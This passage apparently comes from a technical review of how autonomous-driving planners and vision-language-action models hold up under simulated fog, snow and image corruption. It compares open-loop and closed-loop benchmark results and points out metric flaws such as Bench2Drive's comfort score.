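The search needs the effects ordered by severity, so Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 of them using 2,450 simulated drives with DAVE-2. That ranking may not hold for other models, given how much the impact of the original alterations varied between simulators.

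### Open-loop tests of current models

Most recent tests of planners and vision-language-action models use far more capable networks than DAVE-2, but the tests are open-loop. This is true of the next four studies, none of which compares its artificial weather with real bad weather.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA vision-language-action model that, for each scene, writes a short explanation and predicts 64 positions for the car over the next 6.4 seconds. The study applied eight alterations to 1,996 recorded scenes. It measured both the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human drove, and how far each alteration moved the model's prediction.

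| Alteration | Average error against the human's path | Explanations that changed | Predictions that moved by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Heavy fog barely changed the average error, but it changed a third of the model's explanations. One explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to continuing because nothing needed attention. Such changes barely show in the average because the predicted path is already about 2 m from the human driver's, so moving it may bring it closer or take it farther away.

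The differences in the last column are smaller than they look. Each value is the square root of the sum of squared distances over all 64 positions, so 5 m corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.6 m at each position. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe such a change as enough to carry a car across several lanes, but a difference that grew steadily along the path would reach only about 1.1 m at the end. That could still matter beside a kerb or a parked car.

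The prediction moved 5.3 times as far on average when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same, so a changed explanation may be a useful warning sign. However, the model's wording is partly random, and the study does not report how often explanations change between two runs on the same clear image with different random seeds. The largest increases in error came in scenes with stop signals or a vehicle ahead, where mistakes are especially dangerous.

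Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they altered frames independently and that the test could not capture errors that build up as the car moves.

#### Path error and collisions

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, measured both path error and collisions. They altered the camera images and lidar readings in nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, with six effects at three strengths. Each effect covered 250 scenes and 5,689 frames. These are the results for four planners in artificial fog:

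| Planner | Path error, clear | Path error, fog | Collision rate, clear | Collision rate, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.81 m | 0.13% | 0.56% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.75 m | 0.22% | 0.30% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.81 m | 0.29% | 0.44% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.08 m | 0.58% | 0.57% |

Fog raised UniAD's path error by 23% but made its planned collisions more than four times as frequent. Motion blur raised the collision rate to nine times the rate on clear images. A change of a few centimetres adds little to the average error, but it can be enough to make a planned path touch another car.

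Relative scores can mislead too. OpenEMMA looks the most robust because its collision rate did not rise in fog, but in clear weather it already planned collisions about as often as UniAD did in fog. Liao and colleagues also tested their own reconstructions of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, built on a shared language model, so these figures may not match those of the original systems.

#### How much planners use the camera

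Low path error in an open-loop test does not prove that a model interprets the road well. Many planners also receive the car's speed and recent movement, and a car that has been driving straight usually keeps going straight. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) reports that this information dominates path error on nuScenes. It therefore describes a test that controls where the image damage falls relative to a hazard. The test pairs each damaged scene with a clean copy and scores the planned path against the hazard's recorded movement.

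Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, measured directly how much planners depend on their cameras. They tested ten families of vision-language-action models, mainly on 12,146 real scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan by simulating the car along it. The other traffic keeps to its recorded path and the model receives no new images. The score runs from 0 to 100:

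score = 100 × N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N is lower if the car causes a collision, and D is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. P measures progress, T the time margin before a possible collision, and C comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. These are the results for four models:

| Model | Clear | Artificial fog | Artificial snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 88.70 | 85.09 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 89.01 | 88.72 |
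| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 59.22 | 56.87 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 86.19 | 86.13 |

A developer choosing by the clear-weather score would see little difference between these models, but in artificial fog AutoVLA loses 30 points and the others lose less than 3. Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models, and 17 of the 55 possible pairs changed order in snow.

Replacing every camera image with plain grey lowered the scores of AutoVLA and one of Fu and colleagues' own models by between 43 and 50 points. An early version of the model NoRD lost only 18.6 points. That version also had the smallest loss in the main comparison, an average of 0.3 points with motion blur, heavy image compression and noise. Fu and colleagues warn that a small loss can mean a model makes little use of its camera.

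The score also shows how much the consequences of an error depend on the surroundings. Fu and colleagues had one model produce six plans for each unaltered scene. In 143 scenes, the best and worst plans were never more than 1 m apart, but their scores differed by at least 50 points because one of them hit something or left the drivable area. Such a small difference between plans would hardly matter in other surroundings.

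GWMDriveVLA also supports closed-loop driving in CARLA, but Fu and colleagues used this to reproduce published results on unaltered images. They left closed-loop driving with corrupted images, and scenes with natural image degradation, to future work.

### Changing the weather but not the road

Photographs taken in rain and in dry weather often show different streets, so a planner may do worse in the rainy ones because the junctions are harder. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of appearance and road layout. They used the image generator Flux to redraw 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk and dust, without changing the layout. They scored the plans made from these images with an extended version of the NAVSIM score.

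| Planner | Original images | Redrawn images | Loss | Loss with a fixed, general-purpose image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 0.7% |

The results in the table come from five of the ten styles. For the last column, Wang and colleagues replaced each planner's image-processing part with DINOv3, a network trained on a broad range of images, and kept it fixed while they trained the rest. In a separate test with a smaller version of DINOv3, training it along with the rest of the planner increased the loss from 2.2% to 7.5%. DINOv3's resistance to changes in appearance therefore depended partly on not adapting it to the driving data.

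The comparison relies on Flux not moving or erasing anything. Wang and colleagues call the changes in geometry negligible but give no measurements, and the judges in Ruck and colleagues' study rejected more than a third of Flux's weather images. But the small losses with DINOv3 are reassuring, because those planners should have done much worse too if Flux had often moved kerbs or added cars.

Some of the lost points may also reflect sensible caution. GTRS-Dense's progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9 on the redrawn images. Slower progress lowers the score, even in heavy snow.

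### Closed-loop tests of current models

Open-loop recordings can also help a model in a way that a real drive would not. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adjust a planner while it runs, partly by comparing the position it predicted a moment earlier with the car's actual position. Under severe image corruption, this removed an average of 36.4% of the path error and 30.0% of the collisions that the corruption had added. But a human drove the recorded car, so its actual position is a good reference for where the planner should have gone. A car under the planner's control would go roughly where the planner sent it, even if the plan was wrong, so the comparison would be much less informative.

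Researchers have begun to test newer models with degraded images in closed loop. *Hidden Hazards* cites Bench2Drive-Robust, a benchmark that covers camera failures, errors in the car's own speed and position data, and delayed controls. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes tests on 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 km. The program picks one kind of camera damage for each route and applies it to every frame. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other violations.

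*Fail2Drive* (2026) applies paired comparison to closed-loop testing. It pairs each unusual CARLA route with an ordinary one at the same place and with an equivalent traffic situation. The unusual element may be a change in appearance, geometry or the behaviour of other road users. If a model completes the ordinary route but fails on the unusual one, the tester knows what kind of change caused the failure. All of these tests use simulated streets.

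Closed-loop scores need checking too. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examined Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models. Across eight models, the benchmark's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. A corrected score that measures comfort over distance travelled reduced the correlation to 0.06. Under the original score, a model that stopped in artificial fog and never moved again could be rated as very comfortable.
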